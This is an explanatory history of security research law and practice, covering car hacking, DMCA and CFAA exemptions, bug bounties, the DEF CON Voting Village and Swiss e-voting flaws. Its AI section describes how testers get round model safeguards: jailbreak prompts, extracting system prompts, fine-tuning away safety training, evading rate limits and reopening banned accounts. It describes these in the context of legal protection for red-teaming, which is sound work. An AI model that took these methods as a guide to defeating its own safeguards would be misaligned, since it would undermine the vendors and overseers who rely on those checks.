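Makers' ability to send updates over the air probably matters as much as their willingness to repair. Savage predicted in January 2016 that every manufacturer would soon offer remote updates, because the cost of doing without them was too great. GM had already shown the advantage the previous summer, after the researcher Samy Kamkar built a small device that could impersonate a driver to GM's OnStar service, then locate the car, unlock it and start the engine. Digital Trends reported that Kamkar told GM before the story came out, and that GM announced a repair on its own servers almost at once. *White hat hacker* (Korosec, 2015) reported that the repair was incomplete at first, as Kamkar found that the phone app was still vulnerable.

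Kamkar's attack went through the maker's online service, not the car's internal network. Such vulnerabilities can be easier to repair than the Jeep's, because the maker controls the servers and owners don't have to visit a dealer. They can also be more dangerous, since one mistake on a server may expose every car the service covers. Researchers need more permission to look for them, because the servers belong to the maker.

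A bug bounty can give researchers that permission. By August 2015 Tesla was offering up to $10,000 for a vulnerability it could reproduce, according to Packet Storm's *We're Just At The Beginning Of The Auto Hacking Era*. At DEF CON that summer, Tesla's chief technology officer joined two researchers on stage as they explained how they had broken into a Model S, and he gave them commemorative coins. Nobody from Fiat Chrysler appeared with Miller and Valasek. Other carmakers had gone to court to silence researchers, as Volkswagen did over a paper on its immobiliser.

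DEF CON also has a Car Hacking Village, where visitors can practise on vehicles and their parts. It makes car hacking easier to learn, as Miller and Valasek intended their published tools to do. Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest that began in 2024, suits people who already have the skill. Researchers win prizes for demonstrating previously unknown flaws in named products, including entertainment systems and chargers for electric cars, and the organiser passes the details to the vendors before publication. The number of flaws found each year depends on the products listed, the prizes and the number of entrants, so a higher count does not mean that cars have become less secure.

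Car regulation has moved in the same direction as the rules for medical devices. Under UN Regulation No. 155, a maker must have a system for managing cybersecurity to get new types of vehicle approved in the countries that apply the regulation, which do not include the United States. The maker must also keep watching for vulnerabilities and responding to them after the cars are on the road. If it repaired only new cars, as Fiat Chrysler did in 2014, it would have to justify that choice. The regulation does not require makers to let outsiders test their cars.

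## 2015 to 2026: the law makes room for testing without permission

Until late 2016, American copyright law arguably forbade researchers to break into the software in a Jeep, even if they owned it. A company could also go to court to stop them from publishing what they found. Researchers took that risk seriously because of three well-known cases.

In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to try to remove the hidden marks it planned to use to prevent copying. A team led by Edward Felten, who later helped study Diebold's voting machines, succeeded and gave up the prize money so it could publish. In April 2001 the recording industry warned that publication could lead to a lawsuit, and the team withdrew its paper from a conference. The team presented the work that August, after the industry said it would not sue.

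In August 2008, three MIT students planned to explain at DEF CON how to defeat Boston's transit fare cards. The transit authority sued under the federal hacking statute, and a judge blocked the talk the day before it was scheduled. Ten days later, another judge lifted the order, doubting that the statute covered speaking to an audience. The conference had ended by then, but it had already handed out the slides.

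In June 2013 the High Court in London temporarily barred British and Dutch researchers from publishing the secret algorithm in Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that signals the immobiliser to let the engine start. Volkswagen, whose cars used the chip, argued that publication would help thieves. The researchers had told the chip's maker about their findings months earlier. They published their paper in 2015 with one sentence removed.

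### Two American laws

Section 1201 of the US copyright code generally bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress added it in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban can cover a researcher who defeats the encryption on a ballot scanner's program, even if the researcher owns the scanner and copies nothing.

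Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions to the law's ban on breaking digital locks, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the U.S. Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses over the next three years, according to the Federal Register (2024). An exemption covers only breaking the lock. The Librarian cannot exempt people who distribute tools for doing so.

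The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. It matters far more to someone testing a carmaker's servers than to someone testing a car in a garage.

### The exemption for security research

The first broad DMCA exemption for security research came in October 2015. It covered consumer devices, including voting machines, as well as cars and medical implants that no patient was using. Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption Is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015) reprints the conditions. Researchers had to acquire the device lawfully, act in good faith and break no other law, including the CFAA. Except on voting machines, they had to wait 12 months before starting.

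The researchers Felten and Halderman soon petitioned the Copyright Office to drop the list of devices, the requirement to work in a "controlled environment" and the condition about other laws. The 2018 text, which Durusau (2018) quotes in *DMCA Exemptions*, removed the device list and allowed research on a computer or network with its owner's permission. But it still required researchers to comply with every other law. If a company persuaded a court that a tester had violated the CFAA, the tester would also lose the copyright exemption, so the company could have two claims over the same act.

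Halderman and others tried again in the next round, as GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) recounts. They argued that developers should not risk copyright liability merely because it was unclear whether they had complied with another law. The 2021 version replaced the condition with a warning that researchers might still be liable under other laws. The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2024.

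The exemption is therefore a defence against only one law. It would not have helped the Megamos researchers, whose case was about confidential information. It also would not cover a machine the researcher had not lawfully acquired, which could be a problem for anyone who receives one from an anonymous source, as Prasad and his colleagues did in India.

### *Van Buren* and the 2022 policy

The Supreme Court narrowed the hacking statute, the CFAA, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case that did not involve research. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that this did not violate the CFAA, because a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not by using permitted access for a bad reason. It left open whether a contract or written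 policy can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier can, which matters to anyone who tests an online service in breach of its terms.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy's definition of such research covers "testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability", according to techyes' *Justice department cfaa hacking law guideline limits security research*. The department also told prosecutors to avoid charging people simply for violating a website's terms of service. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, credits the change to years of discussion between researchers and prosecutors. Leonard Bailey, who took part, says the department had never wanted to prosecute such work.

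If Bailey is right, the policy mainly put an existing practice in writing. That still helps a researcher whose lawyer wants something to cite. But it binds only federal prosecutors, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also does not stop a state from prosecuting or a company from suing. Companies had brought or threatened the legal action in two of the three early cases, and a public transit authority had done so in the third.

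### What researchers still fear

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports on interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain and with lawyers who had advised them. The researchers named contract law most often as a source of risk, because studying a system can mean violating its terms of service. The CFAA came second and the DMCA third, followed by defamation, Britain's hacking law and fraud. Some said the copyright exemption had not fully settled their worries.

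Some researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole subjects. Others had found vulnerabilities and kept them secret, which is arguably the worst outcome for users, because the vendor cannot repair a vulnerability it doesn't know about and a private collection attracts thieves. One researcher turned down what they called "life-changing money" from a stranger in exchange for their collection and their silence.

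The interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and the study doesn't claim that they do. They suggest that many threats are weak. One lawyer said that vendors often gave up as soon as a lawyer appeared for the researcher. That does little to help a student who has no lawyer, or who relies on a university's lawyers and then learns that their job is to protect the university.

### Why an AI model is different

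A tester who attacks an AI model on its vendor's computers usually opens an account, accepts the terms and types prompts like any other customer, without breaking a digital lock. The terms often forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and a vendor that objects can close the account without going to court.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss nevertheless petitioned for a copyright exemption to study bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, and a group of academics wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" research more broadly, including research on discriminatory, sexual or infringing output. The existing exemption covers security research, but a chatbot that treats applicants differently by race doesn't necessarily have a security vulnerability. The Justice Department wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included the bodies that license copy protection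 for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared the exemption would cover disc players with AI features.

The Register of Copyrights recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the researchers' methods did not appear to violate section 1201.

| Method | Why section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | The tester logs in with valid credentials, even if the terms forbid it |
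| Getting around limits on the number of requests | Spacing requests out respects the limit, and switching internet addresses does not seem to break an access control |
| Jailbreak prompts, written to draw out answers the vendor tried to prevent | The system processes them like any other prompt, and they disable nothing |
| Training the model further so that its safeguards weaken | The earlier safety training is unlikely to count as an access control, and harmless training can weaken it by accident |

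Breaking into the login system itself could still violate the law, but nobody had asked to do that.

The Register also found that an exemption would not have solved the researchers' problem. In one study, Baidu suspended accounts on its chatbot Ernie after repeated jailbreak attempts, so the researchers tested it only on a small scale. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, banned an artist who was investigating whether the generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. He opened two more accounts and finished the work, but Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. Neither company had relied on section 1201. The Register added that an exemption might do harm by implying that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law.

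The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Register must consult, agreed with her about new accounts and request limits but supported an exemption. It thought that a jailbreak prompt could violate section 1201 if it made a model reveal its system prompt, the vendor's hidden instructions to the model. It also gave more weight than she did to academics who said the law deterred them. The Register wanted at least one example of a project dropped because of section 1201 and found none. That is a demanding test, since abandoned projects rarely leave a record. But she was surely right that a copyright exemption cannot reopen a closed account.

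The Hacking Policy Council had asked for both this reading of the law and the exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that researchers threatened under section 1201 can now cite the decision in their defence. But this is only the office's opinion, which a court could reject. Breaking encryption to study bias probably remains illegal.

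### A safe harbor for accounts as well as lawsuits

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) had already proposed that AI companies solve the problem themselves. They reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several of the companies had safe harbors for security research, but these mostly covered traditional problems such as breaking into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper.

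The paper mentions researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended, most often Midjourney. Only three of the seven companies had a visible way to appeal. The paper gives few details of these cases, to protect the people involved, and its account of researchers' fears comes from informal conversations among colleagues. The companies' policies are firmer evidence, though they date from early 2024. The risk of suspension led testers to favour Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own computers without an account to lose.

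The proposal has two parts:

- In a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, which usually means keeping a vulnerability confidential for about 90 days. The company does not get the final say on who acted in good faith.
- In a technical safe harbor, the company promises not to penalise their accounts. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

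One objection to the legal promise is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so somebody who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would gain nothing. Reviewing conduct afterwards works less well for account bans, because the vendor has to decide within minutes whether to cut off a user who is asking for malware, before anyone can examine the user's motives. Approval in advance deals with that problem, but it favours people with institutions behind them, and the artist whom Midjourney banned might not have qualified.

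More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by some of the same people, repeated that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection.

### HackerOne's standard promise

In January 2026 the bug-bounty company HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of commitments that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if a third party sues them over authorised work, according to HackerOne (2026). Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile.

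The wording closes a gap in the Justice Department's 2022 policy. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance before writing its own.

The promise's usefulness depends on which companies make it, and HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers do not have to adopt the safe harbor. CyberScoop described OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping tighter control over their own programmes. OpenAI selects outside testers and commissions their work. In its policy, Anthropic asks researchers to do only what they need to prove a vulnerability and to coordinate with the company before publishing.

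An organisation that adopts the promise can authorise testing only of AI systems that it owns or controls. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model can authorise attacks on the chatbot, but the model's vendor may still object to the prompts. The promise cannot bind prosecutors. It is closer to the legal half of the 2024 proposal than to the technical half, since the announcement does not mention suspended accounts.

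### American law in 2026

The security-research exemption looks safe for now. Researchers petitioned to renew it in August 2026, and on 28 October the Register said she intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one, which covers repairing medical devices rather than testing their security. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The office is also considering new and expanded exemptions, with the first comments due on 7 December 2026. Researchers still need the law explained to them, and the programme of DEF CON Voting Village's *Symposium on Election Security* (2026) included a half-hour talk on what the DMCA means for their work.

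A bill could change who decides on the exemption that researchers must request every three years. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, which Mullin (2026) criticised in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*. According to Techdirt's reprint of the article, the bill would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office, move several powers to the Register of Copyrights, and let the president appoint the Register with the Senate's consent. Mullin's employer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, campaigns for digital rights and opposes the bill because it would make the office more political.

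Another House bill, the annual defence bill passed in July, would direct regulators to make federal contractors accept vulnerability reports about the government systems they operate. *Policy Pulse* reported that August that the Senate's version had no such clause. The clause would give researchers somewhere to send their reports but would not protect them from lawsuits.

The courts have also begun to apply the CFAA to AI agents. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose browser can shop on a user's behalf. The court reasoned that the user, not the toolmaker, accesses the website. Security researchers therefore probably remain responsible for what their automated tools do. The ruling left Amazon free to pursue its contract claims.

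### Britain, Latvia and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime. Pisaniello and colleagues say that its broad definitions, like those in the American laws, appear as written to cover much good-faith research.

A draft law that Latvia's defence ministry published in July 2026 would let anyone probe the systems of essential services to find and report a vulnerability, which the organisation would then have to repair. An organisation could not use its own terms to narrow that right. But the draft protects only tests that do not endanger or overburden the system, whatever the researcher intended, so a careful tester could lose protection if a fragile server crashed. By contrast, American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies published a guide the same month whose model safe harbor requires a "good-faith effort to comply", according to *Policy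 Pulse*. The Latvian draft also leaves the criminal code unchanged. In June, police had opened criminal proceedings against a security expert, Elvis Strazdiņš, after he publicly analysed a breach at the state forestry company.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on vendors instead. Since 11 September 2026, a vendor that learns of attacks exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours and file a final report later. This makes it harder for vendors to conceal attacks, but the deadlines do not apply when a researcher reports a vulnerability that nobody has yet exploited.

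## 2016 to 2019: government bounties and the DEF CON Voting Village

Like a safe harbor, a bug bounty removes a reason not to report flaws, but it also pays people to look for them. In 2016 the US Department of Defense tried a bounty on its websites. In 2017 hackers at DEF CON began taking apart voting machines without an invitation from the makers. The organisers had bought most of the machines second-hand.

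### Hack the Pentagon

The Hack the Pentagon pilot was the US government's first bug bounty and ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016. Its rules were stricter than those of most company bounties. According to *"Hack the Pentagon" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2016), in the US Navy magazine CHIPS, entrants had to be "U.S. persons" and could not be on the Treasury's sanctions list. Anyone who earned a payment had to pass a basic criminal background check or give up the money. The Defense Department excluded its critical systems and opened only five public websites, including defense.gov.

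HackerOne ran the bounty, removing duplicate reports and passing valid ones to a team ready to repair the sites. The first report came after 13 minutes. The figures below come from the Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016), the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* and HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon*.

| Measure | Result |
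|---|---|
| People who registered | 1,410 |
| People who sent at least one report | 250 |
| Reports | 1,189 |
| Valid reports of separate vulnerabilities | 138 |
| Bounties paid | About $75,000, in amounts from $100 to $15,000 |
| Cost of the contract, including bounties | $150,000 |

Only about one report in nine earned a bounty, so much of the work was sorting reports. The department repaired all 138 vulnerabilities, which its earlier penetration tests had missed. The U.S. Digital Service, the government technology team behind the pilot, put the cost at less than $1,100 per vulnerability and said a similar audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million. That comparison probably overstates the savings, because the $150,000 covers the contract but not the department's own staff, and an audit would also have assessed the sites as a whole.

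Hack the Army followed that winter and targeted the Army's recruiting websites. Its 371 registered researchers found 118 vulnerabilities, some of which an attacker could have combined to cause a serious breach, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon* (2017). That is about three times as many per researcher as in the first bounty, but the two programs tested different websites, so the comparison doesn't show that a smaller crowd works better.

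### Who finds the flaws, and for how long

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne and found that discoveries typically peaked within weeks of launch. The rate then fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme produces about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many a week after a year. Individual programmes varied, and Twitter's produced discoveries at a nearly constant rate.

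A falling rate might mean that the bugs are running out or that people are leaving. Maillart and colleagues found signs of both. In their model, each find lowers the chance of another by a constant factor. Rewards tend to rise as bugs get harder to find, but not by enough to compensate. If each find cuts the chance of the next by 20% and raises the reward by 10%, the expected payment falls by 12% each time (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88), and after five finds it is little more than half what it was. Many researchers move to a new programme, where they can expect to earn more.

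One explanation is that each person finds the bugs that suit their skills and habits, then stops finding new ones. If so, a programme gains more from new people than from extra hours by the same ones. This is also a good reason to hold an open event such as a hacker village.

Rewards affect who looks for bugs and which bugs they look for. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top rewards in its main bounty programme. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Google-affiliated researchers, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The programme received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month, a rise of 37%, though the study could not firmly establish that the rewards caused the overall increase. The growth in high-value bugs was clearer. Experienced researchers turned to more valuable targets, and a few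 very productive newcomers joined, but the total number of newcomers did not rise.

### Three years of voting machines

The Voting Village opened at DEF CON in July 2017, a year after Russian attempts to get into US election networks. Its organisers included the computer scientist Matt Blaze and the voting-machine researcher Harri Hursti. Anyone with a conference ticket could enter, and the 2015 copyright exemption let visitors break the software locks on machines the village had lawfully bought. California and Ohio had tested many of the same models in 2007, but their testers had worked under contract, often with source code.

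The table draws on three reports by the organisers: *Report on Cyber Vulnerabilities in U.S. Election Equipment, Databases, and Infrastructure* (Blaze, Braun and colleagues, 2017), a second report with the same title (Blaze, Braun and colleagues, 2018), and *DEF CON 27 Voting Machine Hacking Village* (Blaze, Hursti and colleagues, 2019). It also uses an earlier draft of the 2019 report that the watchdog group American Oversight (2019) obtained from Georgia's Secretary of State.

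| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | More than 25 pieces: paperless machines and electronic poll books, which check in voters | More than 30 pieces, including a high-speed ballot scanner | More than 100 machines, including scanners and ballot-marking devices |
| Where it came from | Mostly eBay and other resellers | Mostly eBay and government surplus sales | The village's own stock |
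| Time | Three days | Three days | Two and a half days |
| Tools | Free software and a keyboard from a local shop | Free software, lock picks and a $10 cable | Whatever visitors could find, including a $28 set of screwdriver bits |
| What the organisers said was missing | Source code, machines with a paper record, back-office systems | Proprietary information, election-management and registration systems | Many models in use, and the time and resources of a professional laboratory |

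The lack of back-office systems was a serious gap. Blaze and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that these systems, rather than the voting machines, seemed to have been the main Russian target in 2016.

The first machine hacked at the Voting Village in 2017 was the WinVote, a paperless touchscreen. Carsten Schürmann, a researcher from Denmark, took control of it over Wi-Fi within minutes, using a ready-made exploit for a vulnerability known since 2003. He could change votes or switch the machine off. The WinVote was an easy target, and Virginia had stopped using it in 2015. Visitors also found the personal records of 654,517 voters from Shelby County, Tennessee, on second-hand poll books that nobody had wiped.

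The most important finding in 2018 concerned the M650, an ES&S scanner that counts paper ballots for a whole county and was in use in 23 states. When it starts, it looks for three files on a Zip disk, an obsolete removable disk. If it finds them and the version number differs from the installed one, it runs the update program on the disk without checking who wrote it. Blaze and colleagues suggested that an attacker could sell disks containing a hidden program to a county that was struggling to buy new ones. The program would not show up when someone looked through the disk, and deleting the visible files would not remove it. Ohio's 2007 study had described the same weakness.

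The summary of the 2018 report was more dramatic than the technical findings. It warned that hacking one M650 ballot scanner could "flip the Electoral College". That would require a close race in the state, a large county, and nobody checking the scanner's totals against the paper ballots. The summary also said that someone could hack a machine used in 18 states in two minutes, less time than it takes to vote. This appears to refer to the AccuVote TSx, a touchscreen machine. A visitor reached its settings menu by pulling off the card reader. In the technical section, Blaze and colleagues wrote that this attack might disrupt voting but, as far as they knew, would not affect the integrity of the votes.

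Other attacks on the TSx could affect the count. In a mock election, visitors voted repeatedly with an altered card, much as Kohno and colleagues had described for the older AccuVote-TS. They also loaded a false ballot file made without the vendor's software. In a separate demonstration, two researchers spent about two hours writing a program that altered ballots as they arrived by email.

In 2018 the village built a simulated election office for attackers to break into. Several people got through its web application, but nobody got past the last firewall to the voter records. The organisers had strengthened the defences since 2017 and limited the attackers to a standard set of free tools, so the result is weak evidence of how secure a real county's network is.

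The 2019 village included more of the paper-based equipment that was replacing touchscreens. The most widely used ballot scanner there was the AccuVote OS, which at least some places in 26 states were using in 2018. Visitors found undocumented functions that could change the scanner's memory card over a network, without touching the card or breaking a seal. A former maintenance worker and an election official confirmed that the functions existed. Blaze and colleagues were still investigating when they published, and did not say how many counties ever connected the scanner to a network, so the 26-state figure does not show how many elections an attacker could have changed.

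The ImageCast Precinct combined a scanner and a ballot-marking device on a shared internal network, so an attacker who took over the marking device could also alter votes during scanning. Visitors booted the machine with their own operating system and played Pong on it. The AutoMARK, another ballot-marking device, accepted a maintenance password that visitors found through Google, but it displayed a warning when they changed the codes for political parties.

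### The children's election websites

In the most famous result of the 2018 village, an 11-year-old changed the vote totals on an imitation of Florida's election results website in less than ten minutes. This happened in r00tz Asylum, DEF CON's area for children, where young visitors attacked imitations of the results websites of 13 battleground states.

The children used a method organisers had taught them called SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a web page that mistakenly runs them. The exercise showed that a child with instructions can alter a website that has this weakness, but not that Florida's real website had it. Noah Praetz, who ran elections in Cook County, Illinois, and had advised the village, wrote in an endnote to the 2018 report that the sites "were not actual replicas". He thought the research was less valuable where election officials were less involved,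 as with the websites.

The exercise also did not show that anyone could change votes. A results website displays totals that officials have counted elsewhere, so changing the display does not alter the ballots or the official count. An attack could still do harm on election night. Blaze and colleagues cite a Senate committee's finding that most Russian attacks on election websites in 2016 used SQL injection, and they describe an attack in Ukraine that put a false winner on an official site. Both are good evidence for having a plan to correct false results, which the report provides.

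Some politicians missed the distinction. Representative Jackie Speier tweeted to ask what a Russian spy could do if an 11-year-old "can change votes on a FL election system". The organisers reprinted the tweet as an endorsement without correcting it.

### Was the test too artificial?

Mother Jones (2019) reported that election officials called the village a "pseudo environment". California's Secretary of State, Alex Padilla, supported the village and attended in 2018, but he wrote that his fellow secretaries of state were right about the conditions, because on election day nobody leaves voting machines open on tables for hours and the public doesn't have unlimited access to them. Praetz added that officials rely on physical controls and audits when they can't repair a machine immediately, often because certification prevents them from changing it. ES&S also dismissed the demonstrations as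 unrealistic, according to a letter that four senators sent the company in August 2018.

The organisers replied that real attackers would have advantages of their own, such as months to prepare and stolen technical documents. They also doubted that the safeguards were as strong as officials said. A visitor picked the M650's lock in under a minute. Another opened the WinVote's front panel in about five seconds with a generic key from a pack that cost less than $4. The log of one WinVote showed that the machine had sent a whole election database, unencrypted, over the internet to an outside company.

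The two sides were partly talking about different stages of an attack. The village was a realistic test of developing an exploit, since anyone can buy a machine on eBay and work on it at home. If anything, it allowed too little time. The officials had the better argument about using an exploit during an election. A weak lock makes an attack easier, but the village did not test whether staff would have noticed the attack.

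In 2017 Blaze and colleagues hoped to add a mock polling place with rules of engagement to the Voting Village the following year. The 2018 mock election demonstrated attacks on the TSx but did not measure how often poll workers would catch them. There was less disagreement about audits. By 2019 the organisers were urging every state to require risk-limiting audits, in which people check a random sample of paper ballots by hand to find out whether the machines reported the right winner.

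### What "every machine was hacked" measures

In Dark Reading's *Voting Machine Systems New & Old Contain 'Design' Flaws*, Hursti said that visitors hacked every system on the first day in 2019 except one that arrived an hour before closing, which they hacked in the first hour of the second day. In 2017 the organisers had similarly reported that visitors "effectively breached in some manner" every piece of equipment, though the details in their report show that this phrase covers a wide range of breaches.

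| Equipment in 2017 | What visitors did | Did they show that they could change votes? |
|---|---|---|
| WinVote | Took full control over Wi-Fi | Yes |
| AccuVote TSx | Found that removing one chip disabled it, and mapped its circuits | No |
| ES&S iVotronic | Copied software from the cartridge that poll workers use, but ran out of time to study it | No |
| AVC Edge | Read stored data, but could not start its software on another computer | No |
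| ExpressPoll poll book | Loaded false settings and disabled one unit, but could not break in over the network | It does not record votes |

The table shows that a count of hacked machines puts full control of an election in the same category as a disabled poll book. It is no reason to trust these models, since earlier studies had already shown serious attacks on several of them. In 2019 the organisers made a stronger claim, that every device had been compromised in a way that could alter votes, ballots or the machine's software. They counted repeats of published attacks as well as new ones. A successful repeat is useful evidence that a vendor or county has not fixed an old flaw, but it doesn't show how hard the flaw was to find.

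A larger crowd also makes a successful break-in more likely. If 300 visitors try independently to break into a machine, and each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A successful break-in still matters, because attackers also need only one success, but it doesn't show whether any visitor could have done it or only the most skilled.

The organisers did not count visitors to the village in 2017, and their reports do not record how many people tried each machine, how experienced those people were or how many hours they spent. Visitors chose what to work on, and few chose the AVC Edge. Bounties can draw people to particular targets with higher rewards, as Google's did, but a village depends largely on curiosity. A log of attempts on each machine, with the time taken and the tools used, would have allowed a rough comparison between models. To measure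 whether tampering would be detected, the village would have needed people assigned to watch for it.

### Effects that can be traced

The effects of the Pentagon's bounty are easy to trace because the Pentagon both received the reports and could make the repairs. It fixed the 138 vulnerabilities, ran further bounties and began drafting a policy to let anyone report flaws in its systems without fear of prosecution.

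The Voting Village had no such power over vendors or counties, but some smaller effects are on record. One organiser started to notify Shelby County about its voters' records. The registrar of Santa Barbara County, California, said his visit in 2017 had led to internal discussions about how to limit disruption to an election. In 2018 more than 100 election officials attended, and the four senators, two from each party, cited the village when they pressed ES&S to accept independent testing.

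Other claims are harder to check. Blaze said the village had turned a handful of experts on voting-machine security into thousands, but that counts anyone who spent a weekend with the machines as an expert. The organisers put the reach of the 2018 news coverage at more than 2.8 billion people. That figure measures publicity at most, and critics thought some of it damaged confidence in elections.

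The village did not end the use of the WinVote, which Virginia had dropped two years before the first event. Some places had already committed to paper-based equipment by 2017, or were considering it, so later purchases do not by themselves show that the hackers persuaded the buyers. The M650 is evidence that disclosure alone may achieve little. Ohio's researchers reported its unsafe update procedure to ES&S in 2007, and visitors to the village found it still there 11 years later.

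## 2019 to 2026: testing and repairing election systems

The organisers of the Voting Village could not repair the machines that their visitors broke into. In 2019, Swiss Post, Switzerland's national postal service, invited hackers to attack an internet voting system that it ran itself and was therefore better able to repair. Swiss law also required it to publish the source code. The hackers found only minor problems, but a few researchers who read the code found ways to falsify an election.

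### The Swiss intrusion test

The test ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019 and simulated a federal vote. According to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*, payments ranged from 100 francs for a suggested improvement to 50,000 francs for a way to manipulate votes undetected. The federal government and the cantons, Switzerland's regions, contributed 250,000 francs.

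The Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* lists several realistic attacks that the rules excluded. Testers could not attack the cantons or the printers of voting cards, or flood the servers with traffic. They earned nothing for infecting a voter's computer or tricking people, unless they could change a vote while the voter still saw the right confirmation. The Chancellery argued that a public test cannot realistically simulate human error. It also denied that the test was meant to prove the system unhackable.

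Of the 3,186 people who registered, 822 asked for voting cards and 80 sent in a total of 173 reports. The authorities and Swiss Post confirmed 16 of them, all in the lowest category, and paid about $2,000. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) announced these results and three critical errors that outsiders had found by reading the source code.

### Why the worst flaws were in the code

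Swiss Post had released the code on 7 February. Anyone who got it from the company had to accept a confidentiality agreement, which forbade publishing a vulnerability until 45 days after the last exchange with the owners about it. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague used a copy circulating online (Haines, Lewis and colleagues, *How not to prove your election outcome*). They described the most serious flaw in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019) on 12 March, halfway through the test.

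The flaw was in how the system kept votes anonymous. A series of servers shuffled the encrypted votes and re-encrypted them so that nobody could connect a vote to a voter. Because a server that shuffles votes in secret could also replace some of them, each server had to produce a mathematical proof that the votes it passed on were the ones it had received.

The proof relied on a commitment, which works like a number in a sealed envelope. Nobody else can read the number yet, and the server should not be able to change it. But the servers set up the commitment scheme themselves, and nobody could check how. A dishonest server could build in a trapdoor, a secret that let it change the number after sealing the envelope. It could then alter votes and still produce a proof that passed every check.

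Haines and colleagues also describe how a malicious server could turn valid votes into nonsense during decryption, and how malicious software on a voter's computer could send a nonsense vote while showing the voter the correct confirmation codes. The second flaw also affected an older version that four cantons had used since 2016. Swiss Post replied that it would have noticed such invalid votes when it decrypted the ballot box, and ruled out any manipulation of earlier votes.

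The intrusion test was unlikely to find the trapdoor because its participants attacked from outside, and using the trapdoor required control of a server inside the system. SCRT, the company that oversaw the test, acknowledged that participants could not directly reach the back-end servers. The proofs were there so that voters would not have to trust those servers, so the failure of 3,186 people to break in was no evidence that the proofs worked.

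Two other teams independently found the trapdoor while Lewis and colleagues were discussing it with Swiss Post. All three discoveries came within weeks of the code's release, which fits the pattern in browser bugs, where most rediscoveries came within a month. This speed is a reason not to keep such a flaw confidential for long when many experts are reading the same code.

According to Lewis in *Evoting security research*, the Australian state of New South Wales used software from the same supplier, Scytl, and had to install an emergency patch during an election. Swiss Post withdrew its system from the May 2019 votes and did not offer it for the federal elections that October.

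### The system's return

Swiss Post held another public test in 2022, with about 3,400 participants, and federal rules now require such tests regularly. In August 2023 the federal government gave Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau licences to try online voting again. Graubünden followed in November, for a limited part of its electorate, according to the Federal Chancellery.

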